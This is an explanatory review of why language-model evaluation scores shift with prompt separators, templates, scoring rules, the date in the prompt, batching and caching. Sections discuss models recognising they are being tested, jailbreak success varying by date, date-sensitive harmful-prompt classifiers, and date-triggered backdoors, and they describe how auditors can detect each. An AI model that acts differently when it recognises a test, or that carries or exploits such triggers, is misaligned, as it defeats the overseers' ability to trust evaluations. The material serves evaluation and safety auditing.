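The gaps on MMLU were large enough that the choice of separator could put any of the compared models first. But the same 30 characters had much less effect on ARC-Challenge, so a result on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict the result on another. GPT-4o's gap depends heavily on the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores (average 69.3, standard deviation 8.8).

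The experiment isolates the separator well, but accuracy alone can't show why scores fell. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25%, and Llama 3.1 (8B) averaged only 39.8% in this set-up. Some separators may have made the model worse at answering the questions, while others may have made it reply in a form the harness couldn't read.

One further test suggests that separators can affect the model's processing. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 (8B) a list of keys and values and asked it to look one up. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. With a line break instead of a space, the model's attention score for the correct key was 25% higher. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text when computing the next token.)

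The simplest remedy was to add a line telling the model which character separated the examples. This raised the average score across separators in every case shown, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5 on MMLU and by 27.9 points for Llama 3.1 (8B) on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. An auditor who uses this remedy should measure the gap between separators again, because the average can rise without the gap shrinking. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on text with randomly varied separators didn't help. The researchers suspect this was because the training text contained no worked examples.

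### Template effects on the raw scores

Accuracy records only whether the final answer was right. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked one step earlier, at the raw score, or logit, that a model gives to the correct answer's token. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and fitted a model of this form:

logit = overall mean + question effect + template effect + remainder

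The template explained more of the total variation than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. All the models were small or old, with at most 4 billion parameters.

This result doesn't imply that templates affect accuracy more than questions do, because a template can change a logit without changing the answer. Suppose the logits for A and B are 4 and 2, and no other token matters. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.88. If a new template adds 5 to both logits, they become 9 and 7, but A's probability is still 0.88. A large template effect on the correct token's logit could include many shifts like this.

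Liu and Chu also studied log probabilities, which don't have this problem. For two prompts with the same meaning, they derive the approximate limit

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts and g measures how strongly the log probability responds to that representation. In Llama 3.2 (3B), ‖Δh‖ grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The limit therefore leaves room for a large change in the answer, although a high limit doesn't prove that the answer changes. When they forced Δh to zero at one layer, the measured sensitivity fell, which is better evidence that the difference in representation matters.

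### Rescoring the same outputs

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from how answers are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and compared conventional scoring with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

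This large difference may not come from the scorer alone, because the researchers also changed how they obtained answers on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read text the model had written. The comparison still shows that option probabilities can exaggerate sensitivity, which matters for FormatSpread because its 76-point figure comes from ranking answers by probability.

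The open-ended benchmarks give a cleaner comparison, since both scorers grade generated text. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, switching to the judge raised the ranking correlation to 0.87 from either 0.59 or 0.40 (the paper gives both figures). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation barely changed, from 0.959 to 0.965. The conventional scorer for MATH already recognised equivalent expressions, so a good set of rules can do as well as a judge.

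The scoring method can change which format looks better. In one stereotype-classification task, Sclar and colleagues found that removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when they ranked the valid answers by probability. When they checked the start of the generated text instead, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. If both comparisons used the same model, as seems likely, changing the scoring method reversed the result.

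An auditor can test for this without running the model again, provided the team saved the full outputs. The auditor scores every output with the original rule and then with a second scorer that doesn't know which template produced it. These are invented results for 1,000 questions:

| Template | Original rule | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 73% |
| Gap | 18 points | 2 points |

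The second scorer removes 16 points of the 18-point gap, so most of the gap came from answers that the original rule marked wrong only because of their form. If the gap had stayed near 18 points, it would have meant that the answers themselves were worse. The auditor should also count flips under the second scorer.

People should then read a sample of outputs from both templates on which the scorers disagree. A judge that has seen the correct answer may give credit for a vague reply. A judge's scores also depend on its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this dependence. Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got similar results for most models. But for Gemini's own answers, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini as judge and 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini,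 so some of the variation came from the judge.

Better answer extraction doesn't remove every effect of a prompt's form. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models whether an item belonged to a short list. They crossed 2,880 templates with 3,024 questions, for more than 60 million prompts in total. Average accuracy was 98.6%, so the effects of form were small. Only 0.14% of replies lacked a clear yes or no that the harness could find, so unreadable answers explain only about a tenth of the errors. Llama 3.3 (70B) correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contained "East", but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped. The most influential feature of the prompt differed from model to model.

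A team may also have good reason to keep the strict rule. If another program has to read the model's answer in production, a correct reply in the wrong form is still a failure. The team should then report the result as a failure to follow the answer format, not a loss of knowledge.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Romanou and colleagues measure something different from Hua and colleagues, though their results seem to contradict each other. Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in performance to meaning-preserving changes for most of the open models they tested, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

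Hua and colleagues mainly report how much a model's average accuracy moves between templates. Romanou and colleagues mark each answer 1 or 0 and divide the variance of those marks into two parts. If a model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of the prompt variants, and p is its overall accuracy, then

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is the variance within questions, and the brittleness score is that term divided by the total variance. Take four questions, two that the model always gets right and two that it gets right half the time. Overall accuracy is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.1875. The average variance within questions is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4, or 0.125, so the brittleness score is 67%. If the model gets exactly one of the two unstable questions right under each prompt variant, every variant scores 75%, even though the wording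 determines whether the model answers half the questions correctly.

Hua and colleagues also collected data that permit a direct comparison. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, at least one template led to a different mark from the others, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. They summarise the agreement between templates with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all templates give the same marks and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For right-or-wrong marks and 12 templates, it converts to the brittleness score:

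brittleness = (1 − κ) × 11/12

Hua and colleagues' kappas for the six benchmarks run from 0.67 to 0.79, which gives brittleness scores of about 19% to 30%, close to what Romanou and colleagues found for commercial models. Hua and colleagues are right that average scores can be quite stable across templates, but many individual answers in their data still change.

Several differences could explain the higher figures for open models. Romanou and colleagues included typos and missing words, which go well beyond layout, and required the models to reply with an option letter. They also ran each prompt only once, so their estimate of prompt variance includes noise between runs, and they therefore describe it as an upper bound. Their paraphrases had little effect on average accuracy, except for GPT-5. This fits the result from Hua and colleagues, whose templates were also paraphrases written by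 a model.

### Prompts that look like a test

Layout can also reveal that a prompt comes from a benchmark. Four lettered options followed by "Answer:" look like an exam, while most people type questions in ordinary sentences. If a model behaves differently on benchmark prompts, or its output mentions being tested, the cause may be the content or only the layout.

A crossed design can separate the two. The auditor takes questions from a benchmark and requests from real users, then presents both in an exam layout and in an ordinary one. These are invented rates at which a model says that it is being tested:

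| Content | Exam layout | Ordinary layout |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 60% | 25% |
| Real user's request | 45% | 10% |

A study that compared only benchmark questions in exam layout with user requests in ordinary layout would find a 50-point difference. In the full table, 35 of those points come from layout and 15 from content. The ordinary version of a multiple-choice question must still include the options, perhaps listed in a sentence, because removing them would change the task.

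The same confounding can affect classifiers that use a model's internal representations to detect whether it has recognised a test. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from the internal representations of Llama 2 (7B) alone, and it was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks. A classifier trained on exam-style tests and ordinary conversations could therefore succeed by detecting only layout. The auditor can check this by testing it on benchmark questions in conversational layout and user requests in exam layout.

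## Testing for dependence on the date in the prompt

Software usually fills in the date in a prompt, so the date, unlike the layout, can change overnight without anyone editing the evaluation. An audit therefore has to begin by checking whether the prompt contains a date.

### Finding the date

To check whether an open model's template inserts the current date, the auditor can print the rendered prompt, move the computer's clock forward a day and print it again. This is safer than relying on descriptions of the template, which can conflict. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that Llama 3.1's template always shows 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list it among those that insert the current date. Llama 3.2's template does read the clock. Mistral and IBM's Granite put the date in a default system message,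 so developers who write their own system message remove the date.

Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used harnesses and leaderboards in August 2026, and none fixed the date by default. They also found 16 conference papers that ran a model whose template inserts the current date. Thirteen of the papers named the type of GPU, but none gave the date in the prompt.

An auditor can't print a hosted model's full prompt but can ask the model for the date. When Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 through the developer API, it gave the correct date. He then added a system prompt consisting only of "speak french", and the model gave the correct date in French, so his system prompt hadn't replaced the hidden one. A model with no tools and no date in its prompt could only guess, so if a model without tools answers correctly on two or three different days, the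 answers show that the date is in its prompt. A wrong answer or a refusal is weaker evidence that the date is absent, because a model can fail to report a date that is in its prompt.

### Running the sweep

With an open model, the auditor can change only the date. To do this, the auditor first pins the rest of the configuration, including the software version and the way the server groups requests. In a pilot by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading the library that runs the model changed 10 of 32 responses, although the date stayed the same.

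The auditor then runs the test twice with the same date and compares the full texts. Equal scores don't show that the outputs are identical, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. If the texts differ under greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, something other than the date still varies between runs.

The choice of dates depends on the question. Pairs of consecutive days show what would happen if the team reran the evaluation tomorrow, while random dates from a longer period show how much results from different months might differ. All dates should follow the template's style, because replacing "14 Jul 2026" with "2026-07-14" changes the format. The team then compares answers item by item and reports churn alongside the change in accuracy.

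Identical reruns are less reassuring when the model samples its tokens, because a fixed random seed makes the decoder use the same random numbers every time. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.60, token B has the rest, and the decoder picks A whenever the random number is below A's probability. With a random number of 0.605, it picks B on every rerun. If a new date raises A's probability to 0.61, it picks A, and the rest of the text may then differ as much as it would with a new seed. The date caused that change, but almost any small disturbance could have done so. The relevant noise floor is therefore the variation between seeds at a single date, and measuring it requires several seeds per date.

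### A year of dates

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models on six datasets with each date in 2024 in the prompt. For each model and dataset, they report the gap between the best and worst dates. The last column of this table is converted from the average gap.

| Task | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Implied standard deviation between dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU, GPQA, ARC-Challenge) | 2.52 | 6.06 | 0.4 |
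| GSM8K | 7.75 | 14.42 | 1.3 |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 4.81 | 7.32 | 0.8 |

Translation scores moved too. From English to Czech, the average gap was 1.88 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

These gaps are large partly because the year has so many dates, just as trying more prompt formats widens the spread. For 366 independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is about 5.9 standard deviations, so

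7.75/5.9 ≈ 1.3 points

Two dates picked at random would then differ by about 1.5 points on GSM8K, on average. The conversion is rough. For Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU, the study also reports the variation between dates directly, and the range is only about 4 standard deviations. At that ratio, the standard deviation on GSM8K would be 1.9 points instead of 1.3. Both are far below the 14 points in the paper's abstract, which is the worst case for one model over a year.

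The sweep probably used about a tenth of the GSM8K questions. The paper lists 1,319 questions and mentions no subset, but eight of the nine GSM8K gaps equal a whole number of questions out of 132. For example, 9.85% is 13/132 and 12.88% is 17/132, and neither matches a whole number out of 1,319. Similarly, seven of the nine MMLU gaps equal a whole number of questions out of 285, which would be five from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

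On a small test, modest churn in the answers causes large swings in the score. If a share c of the answers flips between two dates, in random directions, each score on n questions has a standard deviation of √(c/2n). With 132 questions, churn of only 4.6% gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and so a range of about 7.75 points over the year. With all 1,319 questions, the same churn would give a range of about 2.5 points, so it would affect a leaderboard much less even though individual answers would be just as unstable.

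Some of the score gaps between dates may also be sampling noise. For GSM8K, HumanEval and translation, the models sampled at their default temperature with one fixed seed, and the paper reports no comparison between seeds. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the gaps are larger on GSM8K because a long solution gives the date more chances to change a token. That is plausible, but changing the seed might have moved the scores just as much. Sampling noise might also explain their finding that step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 (8B) more sensitive to the date on MMLU, because that test also switched from reading answer probabilities to sampling text. The ordinary multiple-choice results are better evidence that the date affects scores, because they involve no sampling.

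No date consistently gave higher accuracy. Across the 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice dataset, the median correlation between accuracy and position in the year was 0.02. When the researchers compared one model on two datasets, or two models on one dataset, both scores fell on the same side of their yearly averages on a given date 51% of the time, against 50% by chance. An evaluator therefore can't rely on finding one good date to use everywhere. Adding five solved examples to the prompt only reduced the average multiple-choice gap from 2.52 points to 2.27.

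The 4% variation in the one-week check of GPT-5.1 is surprisingly large compared with that of the open models. It amounts to about eight of GPQA's 198 questions. If 4% was the gap between the best and worst days, it implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, since the expected range of seven draws from a normal distribution is 2.7 standard deviations. The open models had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the same benchmark. GPT-5.1 may be more sensitive to dates, or an update to the model or its servers may have added to the variation.

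The paper's claim that the date matters more than batch size or numerical precision is based on results from one model, Llama 3.1 (8B), on MMLU. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of accuracy divided by mean accuracy.

| Factor | Levels tested | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | every date in 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
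| Order of answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Compute batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Numerical precision | 3 | 0.52% |
| GPU model | 3 | 0.48% |

This measure is very imprecise when a factor has only a few levels. If the levels behave like draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for batch size runs from about 0.40% to 1.24%, and the interval for precision from 0.27% to 3.3%. Both intervals include the date's 0.78%, so the data don't establish the ranking.

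### Churn between dates

Zahran and colleagues counted changed answers instead of looking for the best and worst scores. They tested six models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on GSM8K, HumanEval, four MMLU subjects, and IFEval, a test of following explicit writing instructions. They ran each model on each benchmark with 96 test items and nine dates between 2024 and 2026. They used greedy decoding, and rerunning the first date reproduced every output exactly, so random seeds did not affect the results.

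Between two dates, the median churn was 6.6%, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.3 points. That is close to what we would expect if each changed result were equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With churn of 6.6% on 96 items, the average change in accuracy would then be 0.8 × √(0.066/96), or about 2.1 points. On 1,319 items it would be about 0.6 points, even though the same share of answers would be unstable. In an extreme case, 20.5% of SmolLM3's HumanEval results flipped between two dates while its score moved by 3.5 points.

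The text of the answers changed far more often than their marks. Depending on the model, the text of 38% to 81% of final answers differed between two dates. Analyses that quote a model's answers or sort its errors by type are therefore more sensitive to the date than its accuracy is.

The researchers also compared changing the date by one day with changing the batch size at a fixed date. The table gives churn as a percentage of items, averaged over the four benchmarks.

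| Model | Batch size 8 instead of 32 | Consecutive days | Two dates in 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.5 |

The median across all combinations of model and benchmark was 4.3% for consecutive days and 4.2% for batch size, so Zahran and colleagues describe the two effects as about equal. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the date had the larger effect, but they compared a year of dates with eight batch sizes, whereas Zahran and colleagues compared a one-day change with a single change in batch size. Llama 3.1 (8B) is the only model for which both studies compared the two factors. Its results agree fairly well, because dates spread over a long period also flip more of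 its answers than batch size does in the second study (6.3% against 4.7%). For SmolLM3, Mistral and GPT-OSS, the date has little or no more effect than batch size over any interval.

The date may therefore have no special effect on most of these models, because any small disturbance can change an answer when the model's top choices are nearly tied. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 (8B) had an average confidence of 84% in MMLU answers that stayed the same on every date, compared with 42% in answers that changed. The date is a particular risk in practice because it changes while the team's configuration file stays the same.

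Zahran and colleagues tested dates from 2024 to 2026 and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy compared with the starting date, though 96 items are too few to rule out small losses. An adversarial search found dates far outside that period that lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) by up to 36.5 points, largely because the model refused to answer.

### Judge verdicts and safety tests

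Changing the date in a prompt can affect a comparison between answers even when both would pass a right-or-wrong test. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each model's IFEval answers under two plausible dates, showing each pair in both orders. When the answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. In twelve tests with identical answers, it never picked a winner. A fairer control would have been two different answers produced with the same date in the prompt, for example with different batch sizes. Without that control, the result shows that the judge responds to differences between the texts, but not that changing the date produces unusually large differences.

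Their test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, shows how much the selection of cases matters. They took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 (3B) with the date set to 26 April 2026. Repeating the test with that date reproduced every response exactly. At each of eight other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 15% and 32% of the jailbreaks failed. More than half failed on at least one of those dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

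Some attacks were likely to fail on a new date because the set contained only attacks that had worked once. A prompt that works on half of all dates has a good chance of entering such a set and the same chance of failing on the next date. Attacks that failed in April might have worked on another date, but they weren't in the set, so the experiment doesn't show that the overall success rate changed. The effect may also not be specific to the date, because changing the batch size from 1 to 4 made 9 of 32 stored attacks fail in a pilot.

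A set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones avoids this selection. On 100 of these, no date from 2024 to 2026 changed any model's refusal rate significantly. On a set that also included 100 unsafe prompts, 10% of outcomes for SmolLM3 and 14% for GPT-OSS, the two reasoning models, differed between two dates. Reshuffling the batches at a fixed date changed 8% and 9%, so most of those differences would probably have occurred without a change of date.

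The date also affected classifiers that read Llama 3.2 (3B)'s internal representations to catch harmful prompts. With the alarm threshold fixed, linear classifiers missed 2.4% of harmful prompts with the date used in training and 3.7% to 4.4% with the eight dates that shifted the model's outputs most. The researchers chose which layers to average after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test.

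Controlling the date takes almost no effort with an open model. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date, logging it and reporting it with the other settings, although the score still depends on the date the team picks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to delete the date line where possible and keep the rest of the template.

### Dates that users cannot remove

Developers who use a hosted model may have neither option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises them to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has the current date in UTC. The guide suggests adding a date only when an application needs a different one, such as the user's local date. It doesn't describe a setting for turning off the built-in date.

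Developers can tell a model to assume another date, but the instruction doesn't always work. The February 2026 forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test in which four models were told to behave as if it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, with the explanation that the system message outranked the developer's instruction. This was one informal trial per model, but it shows that setting the date can create a conflict in the prompt. An evaluation that uses a fictional date might then partly measure how the model resolves that conflict.

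Tools can also add a date to the prompt. According to the user report *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, attaching OpenAI's search tool adds about 4,400 tokens of hidden text, including a date, even if the model never searches. The date is in UTC, so in the evening in New York it is already the next day's. A two-hour evaluation started there at 6 p.m. in winter would have two different dates in its prompts.

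It isn't clear whether OpenAI's newest models still receive a date. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6* don't mention one. An auditor should therefore ask each model for the date before a run and save the answer.

The GPT-5.1 check, which used temperature 0 with reasoning turned off, also can't be repeated in the same form on OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the GPT-6 guide, Astra's reasoning can't be turned off, and requests with reasoning must leave out the temperature setting. An auditor would therefore need several runs for each date to measure how much the outputs vary when the prompt stays the same.

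To separate the effect of the date from slower changes in the service, the auditor can run the same questions in the hour before midnight UTC and the hour after it. The provider's date changes between those hours, but the model probably doesn't. Two adjacent hours earlier in the evening serve as a control because they share a date. If, over a week or two, answers regularly change more often across midnight than between the control hours, the date is the likely cause. This method tests only one-day changes, and it works only if the date the model reports changes at midnight UTC, which the auditor needs to check first.

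### December, fake dates and trained triggers

An early claim about dates was that a model worked less hard in December. Willison (2023) published a test on his blog in which GPT-4 Turbo received the same coding task with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Across 477 completions for each version, the average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5% (p < 2.3 × 10⁻⁷).

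The small p-value makes chance variation between completions an unlikely explanation. But the test used only one task and two months, so it can't show that December was special or that the model generally wrote less. More completions of the same task wouldn't fix this. A better design would use many tasks and several dates in every month to check whether the December dates differ from the other dates by more than the other dates differ from each other.

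The month in the prompt can affect some models' outputs. In experiments by Zahran and colleagues, January dates shifted Llama 3.2 (3B)'s output probabilities five times as much as a typical date, and December dates about twice as much. This may be because both months are close to the knowledge cut-off given in the template, December 2023. But January is also the month farthest from the July date used for comparison, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. For Mistral, the year mattered far more than the month.

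In *Fake Date Tests*, Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) deliberately change the date in a prompt to detect models that use knowledge of later events in their forecasts. In one test, a model receives economic statistics from, say, May 2005 and is told to forecast next year's interest rate without using anything it learned about later events. The researchers then give it the same statistics but move the stated date far beyond the model's release. A model that follows the instruction should give the same distribution of forecasts both times. If the distributions differ, the model may be using what it learned about 2006. None of the models they tested passed. Sensitivity to the date suggests that a model's good forecasts of past events may not carry over to the future.

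Developers or attackers can also deliberately train a model to behave differently when the prompt contains a certain date, for example to write safe code when the prompt gives one year and flawed code when it gives the next. Zahran and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) as work on such triggers, and contrast it with their own experiments, in which nobody had planted a trigger.

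Incidental effects of the date occur mostly in close decisions, go in both directions and vary between datasets. A trained trigger should shift one kind of behavior in one direction whenever its condition holds, even where the model was previously confident. An auditor looking for a trigger should plot the rate of a specific behavior, such as inserting security flaws, against the date and look for a step. The trigger might not affect average accuracy on unrelated exam questions at all.

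The sweep must also include the condition that triggers the behavior. A test of every date in 2024 can't detect behavior that starts in 2027. Changing the date line may not be enough, because a model could respond to other signs of the date, such as news of recent events. Zahran and colleagues also cite *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024), which concerns triggers of that kind. To test for them, an auditor has to vary the events mentioned in the prompt as well as the date.

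## Testing for dependence on the batch

Changing the compute batch size can flip about as many answers as moving the date in the prompt by one day, even though the other requests in the batch are not part of the model's input. In a prompt batch, the neighbouring items are part of the input and can change far more of the model's decisions.

### How rounding changes an answer

Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. The hardware has to round to the numbers available, so the order of an addition can change the total. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders:

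- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these three numbers. Other sums depend on the order even in FP32, but the differences are far smaller.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the server splits each sum into blocks, and that the batch size affects how it does so. The numbers for one request may therefore be added in a different order at noon, with 31 other requests in the batch, than at night, with none. This can happen without any randomness in the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a GPU, the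 processor most models run on, gives identical bits every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. But the number of requests arriving at a server varies. According to a passage from the lab's post that Willison (2025) quotes, this is the main reason hosted models give different outputs to the same prompt, and it affects CPUs as well as GPUs.

A rounding error changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two outputs diverged from that token on. The gap between the two raw scores was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, in the first run and almost 0 in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the raw scores were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

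Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured which token probabilities change most with the batch. They ran MMLU questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, padded with other random questions, and compared the probabilities up to the first token at which the outputs differed. In all four models tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed much more than those near 0 or 1. The softmax explains most of this pattern, because a small change ε in a token's raw score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)ε, which is 0.25ε at p = 0.5 but only 0.01ε at p = 0.99.

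Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested how close the top two scores have to be for batching to change a model's choice of next token. They compared a small Qwen2.5 model's choices at 32,640 positions, first alone and then in a batch of 32. In FP16, 62 choices changed, all among the 4.3% of positions where the top two raw scores were less than 0.05 apart. A later run in BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, changed 320 choices, or 0.98%. If every token carried that same risk independently, 63% of 100-token answers would change somewhere.

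### How far the scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding. They used 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) changed only the batch size for three models and compared the tokens they generated. The accuracy rows below are for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

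| Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token choices that change in a batch of 32 (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | 0.98% | 0.14% | 0% |
| Texts with different tokens by token 20 (Khatri) | 25% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024, in points (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy on MATH500, in points (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

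The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, reflects changes of GPU as well as batch size, and the test has only 30 problems. If all 30 answers were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so either many answers changed together or chance inflated the figure. With only twelve configurations, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 6.5 to 15.5 points, assuming the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about 1 point, although over 90% of its BF16 answers diverged somewhere in the text.

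Averaging several sampled answers to each problem makes the score much steadier. In Yuan and colleagues' tests at temperature 0.7, the BF16 standard deviation on AIME fell to 1.72 points with an average of 16 runs and to 0.37 with 64. FP32's standard deviation with 64 runs was higher, at 0.74 points, so differences this small are probably noise.

### Fixing the order of the sums

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released such kernels for the three operations responsible for batch dependence (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention), and LMSYS built on them for a deterministic mode in its server software, SGLang. These kernels make the server slower. mbgsec (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes the lab's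 timings for a job that took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used server program. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60% longer than the default.

FP32 is a simpler remedy but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across configurations. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to widen the gap between their top two tokens. This reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. An auditor can't use that remedy, because it changes the model under test.

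### Cached prefixes

Rounding can differ even when a request never shares a batch. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and a server can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. The server then processes fewer tokens in one pass, which can change the order in which it adds numbers, as a different batch size can.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of prefix reuse by sending requests one at a time. It used 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Repeated runs matched in every token and probability when prefix reuse was off. With reuse on, Qwen2.5 (7B) departed from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. The rate for single answers should be lower, because each task involves about ten requests and a changed tool call alters everything after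 it. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

The outputs also depended on the server's history. One of the two server programs in the study, llama.cpp, keeps a second cache of whole conversations by default. With that cache on, two runs of the same workload disagreed on 20.0% to 28.7% of tasks, depending on task order. When the researchers restored the cache's state before each run, the outputs repeated exactly.

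An auditor should therefore turn off prefix reuse or restart the server before every run. The server's command for clearing the cache may not work. In llama.cpp, it reported success but left the stored results in place. The researchers discovered this from the number of cached tokens the server reported with each response.

### Running the test

The test for compute batches sends identical rendered prompts under these conditions:

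1. each request alone;
2. each request alone again;
3. each request in batches of several sizes, such as 2, 8 and 32;
4. the same runs on a server with batch-invariant kernels.

If two runs of a prompt by itself differ under greedy decoding, a cache may be the cause. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty included this control in every experiment and never saw it flip in a valid run.

The test needs several batch sizes and prompt lengths because some combinations happen to show no effect even when the model is affected. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, the batch had no effect on 512-token sequences. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two tokens at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. An auditor who tried only 512 tokens, or only batches of 32, could easily miss the effect.

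On the batch-invariant server, a request should produce the same text whether it runs alone or alongside others. If the differences disappear there, rounding was the cause. If they remain, the auditor should look for a software fault, such as one that lets text from one request reach another. The server is also useful in other audits, because the compute batch can't explain a difference between two templates that persists there.

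As with dates, the auditor should compare full texts as well as final marks. For classifiers that read a model's internal representations, it helps to separate rows where the text changed from rows where it didn't. Khatri found that changing batch size and precision altered 0.076% of such classifiers' verdicts when they read the prompt. The figure was 12.9% when they read generated text that had diverged between the runs, so most of the instability came from the classifiers reading different text.

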